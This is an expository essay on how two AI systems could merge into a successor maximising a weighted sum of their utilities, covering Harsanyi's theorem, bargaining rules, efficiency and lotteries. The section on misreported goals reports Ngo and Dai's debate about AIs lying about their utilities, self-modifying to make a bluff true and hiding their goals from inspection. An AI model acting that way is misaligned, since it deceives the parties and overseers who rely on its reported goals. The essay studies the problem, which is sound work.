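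Harsanyi answered that Sen wanted people to act as utilitarians while using a terminology that hid it. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right in substance. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" probably did not refer to one precise quantity, so there was no independent measure for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. She calls Sen's objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". But she accepts another criticism, that even if utility does measure each person's well-being, the theorem supports only a weighted sum of it, while utilitarians want equal weights.

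Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen with a proof. Write w₁, …, wₙ for the agents' welfare, and imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare. They assume that each agent's welfare puts certain outcomes in the same order as that agent's preferences do, which still allows utility to be the square root of welfare. They also assume that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and shared indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's own utility is then a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, leaving out the constant. It must also be some increasing function f of total welfare, so

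f(w₁ + … + wₙ) = b₁u₁ + … + bₙuₙ

If one unit of welfare moves from the first agent to the second, total welfare does not change, so b₁u₁ must fall by exactly as much as b₂u₂ rises. This is true however well off the first agent was, so a unit of welfare must always add the same amount to that agent's utility. Utility therefore can't be the square root of welfare, because each further unit would add less. If the functions are continuous and the agents' welfare can vary independently enough, utility has to be linear in welfare. Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions then maximises a weighted sum of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that the weights may be unequal, which they call a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

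Much depends on the assumption that the utilitarian ranking can be extended to lotteries. The ranking in the square-root example can't be, so anyone who thinks that example is possible has to reject the assumption. Fleurbaey and Mongin think Harsanyi could not consistently reject it, and they know of no other utilitarian who would. They regard doubts about expected utility or the Pareto condition themselves as a much more serious objection. Their proof seems to defend Harsanyi well, but less well against a critic who already has those doubts.

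The dispute hardly matters for a merger, which depends only on what A and B prefer. Weymark's point is not a problem either, because a new representation of the same preferences changes the formula but not the successor's choices. Welfare would matter to an outsider asking whether the merger was good for A and B, but the two systems cannot rely on it for a common unit when they negotiate.

### Equal weights from further axioms

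Another approach is to add conditions to Harsanyi's until only one set of weights is left. Peitler and Schlag do this by distinguishing the menu, which contains the options that are feasible now, from the larger set of all possible alternatives. They start with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, strong Pareto and *anonymity*, which requires the ranking to stay the same if the agents exchange preferences. They then consider two conditions from Arrow's work on social choice:

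- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking of the menu does not depend on anyone's preferences about options outside it.
- *Menu independence*: removing an option from the menu does not change the ranking of the rest.

No rule satisfies all five conditions, so Peitler and Schlag weaken one of the last two. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each agent is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. The lottery can differ between agents. If menu independence applies only to the removal of comparable options, just one rule remains. It gives each agent a utility of 0 for their worst option on the menu and 1 for their best, then adds the utilities with equal weights. If they instead weaken the other condition in a similar way, the rule is the same except that it assigns 0 and 1 to each agent's worst and best of all possible alternatives. Both results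 assume at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n agents.

Telescopes and Archive show where the equal weights come from. Telescopes is the best option for A and the worst for B, and Archive is the reverse. Exchanging the two systems' preferences therefore has the same effect as exchanging the two options' labels, so an anonymous rule that also ignores labels must be indifferent between the options. If each system's utilities run from 0 to 1, the weighted sum for Telescopes is A's weight and the sum for Archive is B's, so the weights must be equal. Most of Peitler and Schlag's proof extends this result to menus that contain no such pair.

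The choice of endpoints can change which outcome the successor chooses. Suppose we add Extinction, an outcome in which the species die out before anyone records their genomes. A finds it no worse than Archive, but for B it is as far below Telescopes as Telescopes is below Archive. If B's scale runs from Extinction to Archive, its utility for Telescopes rises to 0.5 and its utility for Split to 0.85. Telescopes now scores 1.5 and Split 1.45, so the successor switches to Telescopes. B loses influence because its scale now includes a much worse outcome, even if that outcome will never be feasible.

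Scaling each person's utility to the options on the menu avoids this problem but creates another. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example in which four kindergarten children each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child dies. If these are the only two options, every child's utility runs from 0 to 1, so the option in which the fifth child dies gets a total of 4 and the other gets 1. They see a use for both rules, but warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

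For bargaining, they recommend the menu version, limited to options that nobody finds worse than no deal. In the original example, with lotteries allowed, A could get at most about 0.77 without pushing B below 0.4, and B could get at most 0.85 without pushing A below 0.3. A's utilities then span 0.47 and B's span 0.45. On the original scales, this makes A's weight about 0.95 times B's, and the successor chooses Split. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this rule depends on what each system could get alone.

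Anonymity is easier to accept when a government chooses for its citizens than when AI systems merge. A system that contributes nine-tenths of the resources may object to having the same weight as its partner. A system could also double its weight by splitting into two copies before the merger, since the rule would count each copy separately.

Other recent papers propose different sources for a common unit. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) derives unique weights from the agents' preferences over lotteries alone. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, generalise the way economists use money. If an extra dollar always adds the same amount to everyone's utility, we can measure all their utilities in dollars. They allow any systematic change to the state of the world to replace the dollar, as long as it has this property for every agent.

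For expected-utility maximisers, more than one such unit can qualify. One gives Harsanyi's sum, another gives the sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1, and a third gives Nash's product, which becomes a sum after taking logarithms. When agents' preferences are varied enough, these rules and simple combinations of them are the only ones available. This makes using von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities look less arbitrary than Weymark suggested. But someone still has to choose the unit, and Caradonna and Raines say this requires further economic or moral considerations.

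### What if an agent misreports its goals?

All these methods require information about what the agents want, and an agent may gain by lying about it. In the example with Extinction, B could claim to find Extinction no worse than Telescopes. This would restore B's original scale, and the successor would choose Split. Under the bargaining version, A could claim that Standoff was worth 0.65 to it instead of 0.3. This would rule out choosing Split outright. The successor would have to choose a lottery between Split and Telescopes that gave A at least 0.65, and B would still do no worse than in a standoff.

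In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that one of the main problems with this kind of merger is that agents may lie about their utilities, and asking them is generally the only way to find out. A weighted sum is therefore not *incentive-compatible*, meaning that agents can sometimes gain by lying. He would prefer the agents to adopt incentive-compatible procedures, such as letting one cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

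Dai replied with an idea he credits to Tim Freeman. A agrees to be replaced by a new system that A and B build together, so B knows exactly what code the new system runs. Ngo answered that this helps only if the code contains an explicit utility function. If it is a neural network that nobody can interpret, B learns little about A's goals. Worse, A could make its lie true. In Ngo's example, an AI demands more cake because it gets very angry without it. Even if that starts as a bluff, the AI might profit by modifying itself until it really does get angry, and it would then pass the inspection.

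Dai accepted that the terms could not be based on what an agent reports, or even on a correct reading of its current utility function. Each side would have to find out the other's real goals, perhaps from records of how the other AI was trained. He thought a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess, which would make lying a much less serious problem. Ngo found this very unclear. He argued that as AIs get better at detecting deception, the AIs they examine also get better at deceiving. An AI's behaviour when it was less capable is some evidence, but it is hard to tell whether the AI has sincerely changed since then or has only learned to hide what it wants.

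Another reply in the discussion suggested that AIs might develop a way to reveal their internals verifiably, on condition that the other side does the same. It argued that AIs able to do this would choose to, because honest partners can reach better agreements. It compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place so that a false alarm would not start a war. Such disclosure would expose a simple bluff about Standoff. It would not expose an AI that had already rewritten its goals to strengthen its position, unless it also revealed a reliable history of how the AI acquired those goals.

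## Is every efficient agreement the maximum of some weighted sum?

Harsanyi's theorem is about the successor's whole ranking of lotteries, and one set of weights accounts for every comparison in it. People often confuse this with a result about a single choice. If the feasible set is convex and A and B have settled on an efficient point in it, by whatever means, some set of nonnegative weights gives that point the highest weighted sum.

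The result about a single choice assumes much less, since the successor need not have any preferences over lotteries. But its conclusion is also weaker, because the weights that fit one choice may not fit the next, and a successor will make many choices.

### The supporting line

On a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the feasible set is a filled convex shape, and an efficient point P lies on its edge. The points both above P and to the right of it fill a quarter of the plane with P at its corner. These are all the points that both systems would prefer to P. None of them is feasible, because if one were, P would not be efficient.

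The shape and the shaded region are both convex, and they do not overlap. By a standard theorem of geometry, some straight line has the shape on one side and the shaded region on the other. The line must pass through P, which belongs to the shape and is also the corner of the shaded region. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the shaded region. So it is horizontal, vertical or slopes downwards, and we can write it as

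ax + by = c

where a and b are zero or positive, and at least one of them is positive. In the shaded region ax + by is greater than c, and in the feasible set it is at most c. At P it equals c. With weights a and b, then, no feasible point has a higher weighted sum than P. Mathematicians call this a supporting line. With three agents it becomes a plane, and the argument is the same for any number.

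In the original example, Split is a corner of the feasible set. A line through Split can pivot without entering the set, so a range of weights leads to Split. Along a straight stretch of the frontier, only one line touches the set without entering it. The midpoint between Split and Telescopes, (0.8, 0.35), maximises the weighted sum only when A's weight is exactly 1.75 times B's. Those weights give every point on that stretch the same score, so the weights alone would not lead the successor to the midpoint.

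The proof needs the set to be convex. Suppose the only outcomes are Telescopes, Archive, Wreck and Duplicate, and the successor cannot randomise. Duplicate, at (0.3, 0.5), is efficient because every other outcome is worse for A or for B. But its weighted sum, 0.3a + 0.5b, is at most 0.8 times the larger weight, while the better of Telescopes and Archive scores the larger weight itself, so no weights select Duplicate. Randomising would add the points between these four, and Duplicate would no longer be efficient.

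### Zero weights and missing points

If every weight is positive, the maximum of the weighted sum is always efficient, since any point that was better for one agent and worse for none would have a higher sum. However, some efficient points do not maximize any positively weighted sum. *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) starts from this fact.

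Some efficient agreements maximize a weighted sum only if one party's weight is zero. Suppose the feasible pairs of utilities for A and B form a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The point (1, 0) is efficient because A gets less everywhere else. The only line tangent to the disc there is vertical, so the weights must be 1 for A and 0 for B. Any positive weight for B moves the maximum. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the successor chooses roughly (0.995, 0.0995), so A loses about 0.005 and B gains almost 0.1. Even a tiny weight on B moves the maximum because the disc's edge is nearly vertical around (1, 0), so B's first gains reduce A's utility very little.

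Allowing zero weights includes the point again, but it also includes wasteful outcomes. Suppose the successor could destroy some of what B values, reducing B's utility by up to 1 without affecting A's. This stretches the disc downwards and gives it a vertical edge from (1, 0) to (1, −1). With a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B, every point on that edge ties for the highest score, although only the top one is efficient.

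So if we want an "if and only if" statement with non-negative weights, we have to use *weak efficiency*, which requires only that no feasible option is better for every agent. The supporting-line proof assumed only this, because the shaded region contained only points that both systems preferred to P. Conversely, an option that was better for everyone would have a higher weighted sum as long as at least one weight was positive. In a convex set, therefore, the weakly efficient points are exactly the maxima of such non-negatively weighted sums. An earlier draft by Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, notes that Yaari used this version in 1981, and calls weak efficiency the less satisfactory standard. For example, the point (1, −1) is weakly efficient even though the successor could raise B's utility by 1 without lowering A's.

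The missing points can be approached gradually. With weights of 1 and 1/n, the successor's choice on the disc approaches (1, 0) as n grows. In 1953 Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved that every efficient point is a limit of points that maximise positively weighted sums. Every such limit is also efficient when there are two agents, but it may not be when there are three, as Che and colleagues show with an example adapted from the 1953 paper.

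The feasible set in the example contains part of a circle, along which agent 1 gets s, agent 2 gets c and agent 3 gets nothing, with s² + c² = 1. It also contains the point V = (0, 1, 1) and all mixtures of these points. While s is positive, each point on the arc maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, such as s, c and any positive number less than 1 − c. Agent 1 would lose s by moving from that point to V. As s shrinks to zero, the arc reaches (0, 1, 0), where agent 1 gets nothing. Moving to V then gives agent 3 one unit more and makes no one worse off, so the end of the arc is inefficient even though every earlier point is efficient.

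Che and colleagues found an exact condition for efficiency that involves maximising in rounds. The first round maximises a weighted sum in which some agents may have zero weight. Each later round maximises another weighted sum, but only among the points that tied for best in the round before. It must give positive weight to every agent that already had it and to at least one more, until the last round gives positive weight to everyone. If the feasible set is convex and contains its own boundary, a point is efficient if and only if it remains after some such sequence of rounds. With two agents there are at most two rounds. On the stretched disc, weights of 1 and 0 leave the vertical edge, and weights of 1 and 1 then select the top of it.

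Geometers already knew how to isolate any corner or flat face of a convex set by maximising a sequence of weighted sums, but some of the weights might be negative. To complete the proof, Che and colleagues had to show that the weights can be chosen to be non-negative, and positive for everyone by the last round, exactly when the face consists of efficient points.

They also combine the rounds into a single sum by allowing infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. On the stretched disc, A's weight would be 1 and B's would be infinitesimal. B's utility would then only break ties, so the successor would violate continuity and not be an expected-utility maximiser.

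This complication does not arise when there are finitely many outcomes and the successor can choose any lottery over them. The feasible set is then a polygon, or its counterpart in more dimensions, and the supplement by Che and colleagues (2024) proves that every efficient point of such a set maximises a sum with positive weights. But a polygon with thousands of sides is almost a disc, so the weights may still be very unequal.

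### Do the weights guide the choice or only describe it?

In the LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem*, Nisan used the supporting-line result to argue that people should maximise expected utility, crediting the theorem to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. Someone might care about several things, such as their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, but have no settled way of trading them off. When they choose a policy for the rest of their life, they can pick between two policies at random, so the set of expected results is convex, and any efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the things they care about. Harsanyi's theorem could not support this argument because it already assumes that the final decision-maker maximises expected utility.

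One commenter objected that efficiency can be the wrong aim. Suppose you need both food and water to survive, and can have either 100 units of each or 1,000 units of only one. A coin flip between 1,000 of food and 1,000 of water gives you 500 of each on average, which is more than 100 of each. But you would die after about a day instead of living for a hundred. This is a good reason not to treat food and water as separate values. The objection does not apply to A and B, because their utilities already measure how much they want each lottery.

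Dai's objection in the same discussion does affect them. A decision procedure chooses a point from any feasible set it is given. If that point is always efficient, each choice maximizes some weighted sum, but different sets may need different weights, and then no single weighted sum can reproduce the procedure.

Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains, is a procedure of this kind. Let x be A's utility and y be B's, and suppose they get (0, 0) if there is no deal. The frontier is the curve y = 1 − x², and anything between it and the axes is feasible. Nash's solution maximises

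x(1 − x²) = x − x³

The slope of this expression is 1 − 3x², which is zero when x = 1/√3. So A gets about 0.577 and B gets about 0.667. The slope of the frontier at that point is −2x, or about −1.155, so on the supporting line A's weight is about 1.155 times B's.

If the two systems exchange roles, the frontier becomes x = 1 − y². Nash's solution then gives A 0.667 and B 0.577, and the weights that produce the same point are in the ratio 0.866 to 1. A successor that kept the ratio from the first frontier would instead choose about (0.81, 0.43), which is much better for A and worse for B.

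In both cases, we solved Nash's problem without using the weights, then calculated their ratio from the slope. Dai asked why anyone would calculate the bargain, derive weights from it, and then build an expected-utility maximiser to find the same point again, when they could program the AI to apply the bargaining rule.

A single choice can also be described in many other ways. On the first frontier, equal weights lead to (0.5, 0.75). The same point maximises x^0.4 × y^0.6, which is Nash's product with unequal bargaining powers, and it maximises the lower of 3x and 2y. In their supplement, Che and colleagues prove that a sequence of Nash bargains, with suitable bargaining powers, can reach any efficient point at which every agent gains. The efficiency of an agreement between A and B therefore gives us no reason to think they used a weighted sum to reach it.

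Sometimes the weights do not determine a unique choice. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must award an indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's solution requires a coin flip. The coin flip maximizes the weighted sum only if the weights are equal, and equal weights make the arbitrator indifferent between flipping the coin and awarding the item to either person outright.

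### Settling the weights in advance

Nisan replied that the objection looks different if the agents have a prior over feasible sets. Suppose A and B expect the successor to face one of the two curved frontiers, each with probability one half. If the successor applies Nash's solution to whichever one arises, each system's expected utility is (0.577 + 0.667)/2, or about 0.622. If it uses equal weights, it chooses (0.5, 0.75) on the first frontier and (0.75, 0.5) on the second. Each system's expected utility is then 0.625, so both would rather build the successor with equal weights.

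That gain is tiny, but it can be much larger with other frontiers. Suppose the curves are replaced with two straight lines, one from (10, 0) to (0, 1) and the other from (1, 0) to (0, 10). Nash's solution picks the midpoint of each, (5, 0.5) and (0.5, 5), for an average of 2.75 per system. A successor with equal weights gives everything to whichever system can gain 10, so each system averages 5.

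We can see why by treating a plan for both cases as one choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two feasible sets, and let the plan choose (x₁, y₁) from the first and (x₂, y₂) from the second. If both sets are convex, so is the set of expected utility vectors that plans can produce. By the supporting-line argument, any efficient plan maximises

a(p₁x₁ + p₂x₂) + b(p₁y₁ + p₂y₂)

for some weights a and b. Rearranged, this is

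p₁(ax₁ + by₁) + p₂(ax₂ + by₂)

The successor can make each choice separately, so the total is maximised only if each bracket is maximised. This means it must maximise the same weighted sum in both cases. A procedure whose choices require different weights in different cases, as Nash's do here, is efficient in each case but inefficient as a plan. The argument holds only if A and B agree on the probabilities. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has studied what happens when they disagree.

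Myerson (1981) had reached a similar conclusion in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. He considered rules that choose a point from every feasible set and required them to be linear, which means, roughly, that agreeing on a plan before the uncertainty is resolved gives the same expected result as choosing afterwards. He proved that an efficient rule with this property must maximise a weighted sum. For two people, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) requires only weak efficiency and shows that the linear rules are exactly the weighted-sum rules that break ties in an egalitarian way.

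Myerson also proved a theorem that replaces linearity with a concavity condition. Together with efficiency and a requirement that removing unchosen options does not change the choice, this condition allows egalitarian rules as well as weighted sums. An egalitarian rule that equalises gains would give each system about 0.618 on either curved frontier. If the systems applied the rule in advance to plans covering both frontiers, each would get 0.625, the same as with equal weights. So even negotiators who care only about equal gains may do better to bargain once, over plans, and then keep the weights fixed.

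The rule that scales each agent's utilities from 0 to 1 and adds them also does well by this standard. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, found that this rule, unlike Nash's solution, is efficient in advance when the parties treat their problem as a lottery over future bargaining problems. It gives the two systems equal weights on both curved frontiers, because each system can gain at most 1 on either. But the scales have to stay fixed from one decision to the next. If A and B rescaled their utilities for each of the straight frontiers, the weights would change from 0.1 and 1 to 1 and 0.1, and the successor could easily lose the increase from 2.75 to 5.

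Dai was not fully persuaded by Nisan's reply, because the weights now depend on the prior. If A and B are certain of the first curved frontier, Nash bargaining matches a weight ratio of 1.155 to 1. If they think the two frontiers are equally likely and bargain over plans, symmetry makes the ratio 1 to 1. No single weighted sum, then, still reproduces the procedure for every prior. Nisan added a note to the post conceding that it is unclear whether someone who adopts weights partway through life should use their present beliefs or their earlier ones.

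I think this is less of a problem for a merger, which happens at a definite time. 

A and B can bargain over plans using the beliefs they hold when they build the successor, and the successor can then keep the weights they agree on. This also answers Dai's question about redundant work. A and B need only estimate what each ratio of weights would give them on average. They can leave the individual decisions to the successor, which will make them using the agreed weights.

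Dai is still right on the narrower point that efficiency alone does not show that an agent should calculate expected utilities. Nisan came to agree that a policy can maximise a weighted sum even if the agent following it never computes one. A and B could give the successor a table of choices or a set of rules of thumb, as long as its choices maximised the weighted sum.

Such a table would not help with a decision that nobody foresaw. If A and B gave a situation zero probability, the successor's behaviour there does not affect their expected utilities, so the argument from plans does not restrict it. The successor could switch to new weights, or to Nash's solution, and the original plan would still be efficient. Harsanyi's theorem covers these situations, but only because its assumptions apply to every lottery, foreseen or not. If A and B want the same weights to apply to decisions they never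 imagined, they have to build that into the successor.

They also have to stop each other from renegotiating. On the straight frontier from (10, 0) to (0, 1), a successor with equal weights gives B nothing, so B would gain from a new bargain, as A would on the other frontier. If the successor let either system renegotiate whenever it was losing, and the new bargains followed Nash's solution, each would again expect 2.75 instead of 5.

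## When does a merger need a lottery instead of a fixed compromise?

On the two straight frontiers, each system could accept getting nothing from one decision because it expected to win the other. If the successor makes only one decision that matters, the loser gets no such compensation. Dai described such a case in September 2008, in the message questioning whether two expected-utility maximisers would always agree to merge into a third.

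Suppose one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each has a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe within reach becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise, so they can't both succeed. Both would fail if they fought a mutually ruinous war, so they have a reason to cooperate. But the obvious compromise, dividing the universe evenly, would also give each a utility of 0, because 50% is below the threshold.

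Suppose they build a successor that maximises a weighted sum. Dai gave no success chances, so assume for illustration that a successor devoted to paperclips reaches the 60% threshold with probability 0.9, and one devoted to staples reaches it with probability 0.85. With weight w on paperclips and 1 − w on staples, pursuing paperclips scores 0.9w and pursuing staples scores 0.85(1 − w). The scores are equal when w is 0.85/1.75, or about 0.486. The successor makes only paperclips if w is higher, makes only staples if w is lower, and is indifferent at exactly that value.

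With equal weights, a small difference in the success chances would leave the staple AI with nothing, so it would refuse to merge if it knew the chances in advance.

A fair coin avoids this. If the two AIs toss it and the successor pursues the winner's goal, the paperclip AI's expected utility is 0.45 and the staple AI's is 0.425. Dai wrote that the AI with the less likely goal should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance of success. That seems right for evenly matched AIs that expect a war to do little damage. Otherwise the acceptable odds depend on what each could get by fighting. If a war would give the paperclip AI a 50% chance of success and the staple AI a 30% chance, the paperclip AI would reject a fair coin. But a coin that picks paperclips 60% of the time gives them 0.54 and 0.34, so both do better than they would by fighting.

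### A compromise that no weights select

In a slightly different case, each AI values an even split of the universe at 0.4, and the other numbers stay the same. The last three columns give the weighted sum for three values of w.

| Option | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | w = 0.3 | w = 0.486 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.437 | 0.63 |
| Staples | 0 | 0.85 | 0.595 | 0.437 | 0.255 |
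| Even split | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.433 | 0.437 | 0.443 |

If the successor can't randomise, the even split is efficient, since either alternative leaves one AI with nothing. But no choice of weights makes it the highest-scoring option, because it always scores 0.4 and the better of the other two fixed options always scores at least 0.437.

The fair coin is better for both AIs than the even split, so a successor that maximises a weighted sum is right to reject the split. The problem is that it instead gives one AI everything it can.

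If the even split is worth 0.6 to each AI, the merger doesn't need a lottery. Both AIs prefer the split to a coin flip, and the split has the highest weighted sum whenever w is between about 0.29 and 0.67.

A lottery can be better for both AIs than a fixed split if the split is worth less than 0.437 to each, because a coin that picks paperclips with probability 0.486 gives each AI 0.437. If the split is worth more than that to each, no lottery between the two goals is better for both. The coin's odds can matter when the split is worth close to 0.437. For example, the 0.486 coin is better for both than a split worth 0.43 to each, but a fair coin isn't, because it gives the staple AI only 0.425.

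### How lotteries fill in the feasible set

On a graph, an even split worth 0.4 to each lies below the straight line from Paperclips to Staples, so without lotteries the feasible set is not convex and its frontier has a dent there, like the one at Duplicate in the earlier example. Lotteries fill in every dent, so the points at the bottom are no longer efficient. An even split worth 0.6 to each lies above the line, where no lottery can improve on it.

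With n agents, a lottery over at most n outcomes can reach any efficient point that lotteries make available, so two agents need at most two outcomes.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) models two parties who jointly design a machine with this ability. The machine can generate random numbers before or during its first action, and they affect the world only through its actions. It uses them to pick one of several policies (complete plans for how to act on whatever it observes) and then follows that policy permanently. As in Nisan's argument, this makes the feasible set convex, so the supporting-line result applies.

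The choice has to be permanent. If the successor tossed a new coin for every galaxy, it would make roughly half paperclips and half staples, and in Dai's original example both AIs would get nothing.

Engineers have run into the same dents in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Sometimes designers have to combine several rewards, such as one for speed and one for saving fuel, into a single number. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning when the model of the world is uncertain, calls fixed weights by far the most popular way to do this.

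*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared fixed weights with two alternatives in small simulated environments. With fixed weights, the learner failed to find solutions in the dented parts of the frontier, even across 11 settings of the weights. Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result, found many more of them but not all. The learners had found some of the missing solutions during training and then lost them. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a whole set of efficient trade-offs instead of a single score, missed only one solution in one of the tests. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn to follow different priorities, a smoothed version of the Chebyshev method also coped with dents better than weighted sums did, but it still had difficulty when the frontier had gaps as well.

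In the paperclip example, the Chebyshev method would pick the even split, which is worth 0.4 to each AI. The ideal result is (0.9, 0.85), the most each AI could get. The even split falls short of this by 0.5 for one AI and 0.45 for the other, whereas Paperclips and Staples each leave one AI short by at least 0.85. But a fair coin toss between Paperclips and Staples falls short by only 0.45 and 0.425. A method that can find compromises inside a dent is therefore useful mainly when the designers can't randomise, or don't want to.

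Mixing policies, when possible, reaches results that fixed weights miss. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, with mixing, the achievable results form a convex shape with flat faces and corners. Every efficient corner is best for some set of positive weights, and every other efficient point is a mixture of corners.

*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) studies trade-offs between a decision-maker's performance and fairness. It shows that random policies extend the frontier exactly when the frontier of the non-random policies curves inward somewhere. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when designers want to favour whichever objective is doing worst, random policies can achieve fair results that non-random policies cannot.

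A trained delivery robot makes many trips, so it can alternate between a fast policy and an economical one, and its owner gets roughly the average of the two. But the AIs merge only once, so the loser of the toss gets no later turn, and its 0.425 measures only how good the deal looked beforehand.

### Dividing a dollar

A frontier can also be flat instead of dented. Suppose A and B divide a dollar and each one's utility is the fraction it receives. The frontier is then the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). An even split is efficient and gives the same expected utilities as a coin toss for the whole dollar, so neither system gains from a lottery.

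A weighted sum is still a poor way to give A and B fifty cents each. The successor gives the whole dollar to whichever of them has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all the divisions, so a tiny difference might decide which one it picks. For instance, if sending a dollar to B cost one cent, it would give everything to A.

Both AIs can gain from a lottery where there is a dent. On a flat stretch, a fixed division is just as good as a lottery, and they only need some way to make the successor choose it.

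The LessWrong commenter cousin_it argued that AIs aiming for a point on a flat stretch of the frontier would toss coins to choose which expected-utility maximiser to become, and would merge without coins where the frontier is curved. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a PhD student in computer science, objected that a merged agent with the right weights is indifferent between all the points on the flat stretch, and asked why the AIs wouldn't just merge with those weights.

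Letting the successor choose any point on the line would be efficient, but A and B are not indifferent between those points. The successor might choose the end where B gets nothing, and if B could get thirty cents without a deal, it would be foolish to take that risk. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem for his own model. Weights can narrow the choice to a flat part of the frontier, but some points there may leave a party worse off than with no deal.

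### Ways to settle on a point

Several remedies are available. In the comments on *Complete Class* (2018), a LessWrong post by abramdemski, cousin_it proposed three steps that together would let merging AIs reach any point on the frontier:

1. Choose weights for the utility functions. This reaches all the corners.
2. Add a rule for breaking ties, such as "maximise U + V, and among the ties maximise U". This reaches some points at the edges of flat parts.
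3. Choose at random which of these goals to give the merged AI. This reaches the remaining points on the flat parts.

Another commenter, jessicata, replied that the tie-breaking rule was unnecessary, since every point on a flat face is a mixture of the face's corners. This is true of the paperclip and dollar examples. But cousin_it was thinking of a frontier that passes smoothly from flat to curved, with no corner where the two parts join, and jessicata accepted this as an exception.

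For an example of such a frontier, suppose B's utility is y = 1 − x when A's utility x is at most 0.5, and y = 1 − x − (x − 0.5)² when x is larger. With equal weights, every point on the straight part ties for the highest weighted sum, and breaking the tie in A's favour selects (0.5, 0.5), where the straight part meets the curve. No other weights select that point, and no lottery over other points gives the same expected utilities.

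In practice the AIs would lose almost nothing by leaving out the tie-breaking rule. If A's weight is 2% higher than B's, the successor chooses about (0.51, 0.49), and a smaller difference brings the choice closer to an even split. jessicata's simpler scheme can therefore get as close to any efficient point as the AIs want.

Tie-breaking can also work without a lottery. For the dollar, equal weights plus the rule "among ties, choose the most equal division" give fifty cents each. But the rule only applies to exact ties, so a one-cent transfer fee would make it irrelevant. It also doesn't help with paperclips and staples, because either way of breaking that tie leaves one AI with nothing, unless the rule is to toss a coin.

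Drawing the weights at random before the merger works in both cases, and whichever weights come up, the successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. The simplest version is to draw one AI's goal, giving it a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. But this can be wasteful. Suppose the staple AI would value a small museum of staples in a universe of paperclips at 0.1, and that building it would lower the chance of enough paperclips from 0.9 to 0.89. A successor that cares only about paperclips won't build the museum.

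The AIs can do better by using a lottery between two less extreme weights on paperclips, say 0.6 and 0.4. At a weight of 0.6, the successor makes paperclips and builds the museum, and at 0.4 it makes staples. If the lottery picks 0.6 with probability 0.51, the paperclip AI's expected utility is about 0.454 and the staple AI's is about 0.468. Both are higher than the 0.45 and 0.425 they get from a fair coin flip between the two complete goals.

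A random draw is also a mistake where the frontier curves outward. If the frontier is a quarter of a circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a successor with equal weights gives each system about 0.71, but a coin toss between the two ends gives each only 0.5. A lottery can be efficient only if every option in it maximises the same weighted sum, and no two points on the quarter circle do. So the AIs should find where the frontier is flat, including any flat stretches that lotteries create across dents, before they decide to randomise.

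The toss also has to be binding. If the staple AI loses, it expects nothing from the deal and might do better by fighting. Both AIs would want to hand over their resources before the toss and to use a source of randomness that neither can predict or rig.

Critch suggests avoiding the coin flip by changing the parties' utility functions slightly so that the frontier becomes curved. He left the form of the change for later work, but the dollar example can illustrate one possible change. We could subtract 1% of the square of each system's share from its utility, so that a whole dollar is worth 0.99 and half a dollar is worth 0.4975. Each system then values its first cents slightly more than its last ones. With equal weights, the successor's only best choice is to give each system fifty cents. If A's weight is about 0.8% higher than B's, A gets seventy cents.

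The smaller the adjustment, the more precisely the systems have to set the weights. In this example, a weight advantage of slightly over 2% gives A the whole dollar. A also gets everything, even with equal weights, if sending money to B costs 3% in fees. The adjustment therefore has to be larger than any such practical effects the AIs expect, so it is less tiny than Critch's phrase "tiny utility adjustment" suggests.

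A small adjustment also can't replace the coin in Dai's original example. The dollar can be divided in ways that fall between the two extremes, and the adjustment makes those divisions slightly more attractive than the extremes. Between Paperclips and Staples, the only options worth considering are lotteries. Their expected utilities lie on a straight line between the utilities of the two outcomes, whatever numbers we assign, so no adjustment can make a lottery better than both outcomes.

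### When can a merger do without a lottery?

The paperclip and staple AIs need a coin flip because each of them values half the universe much less than half as much as the whole. Most resources are probably not like this. An agent with several possible projects will usually start with the best ones, so its first resources are worth more to it than its last.

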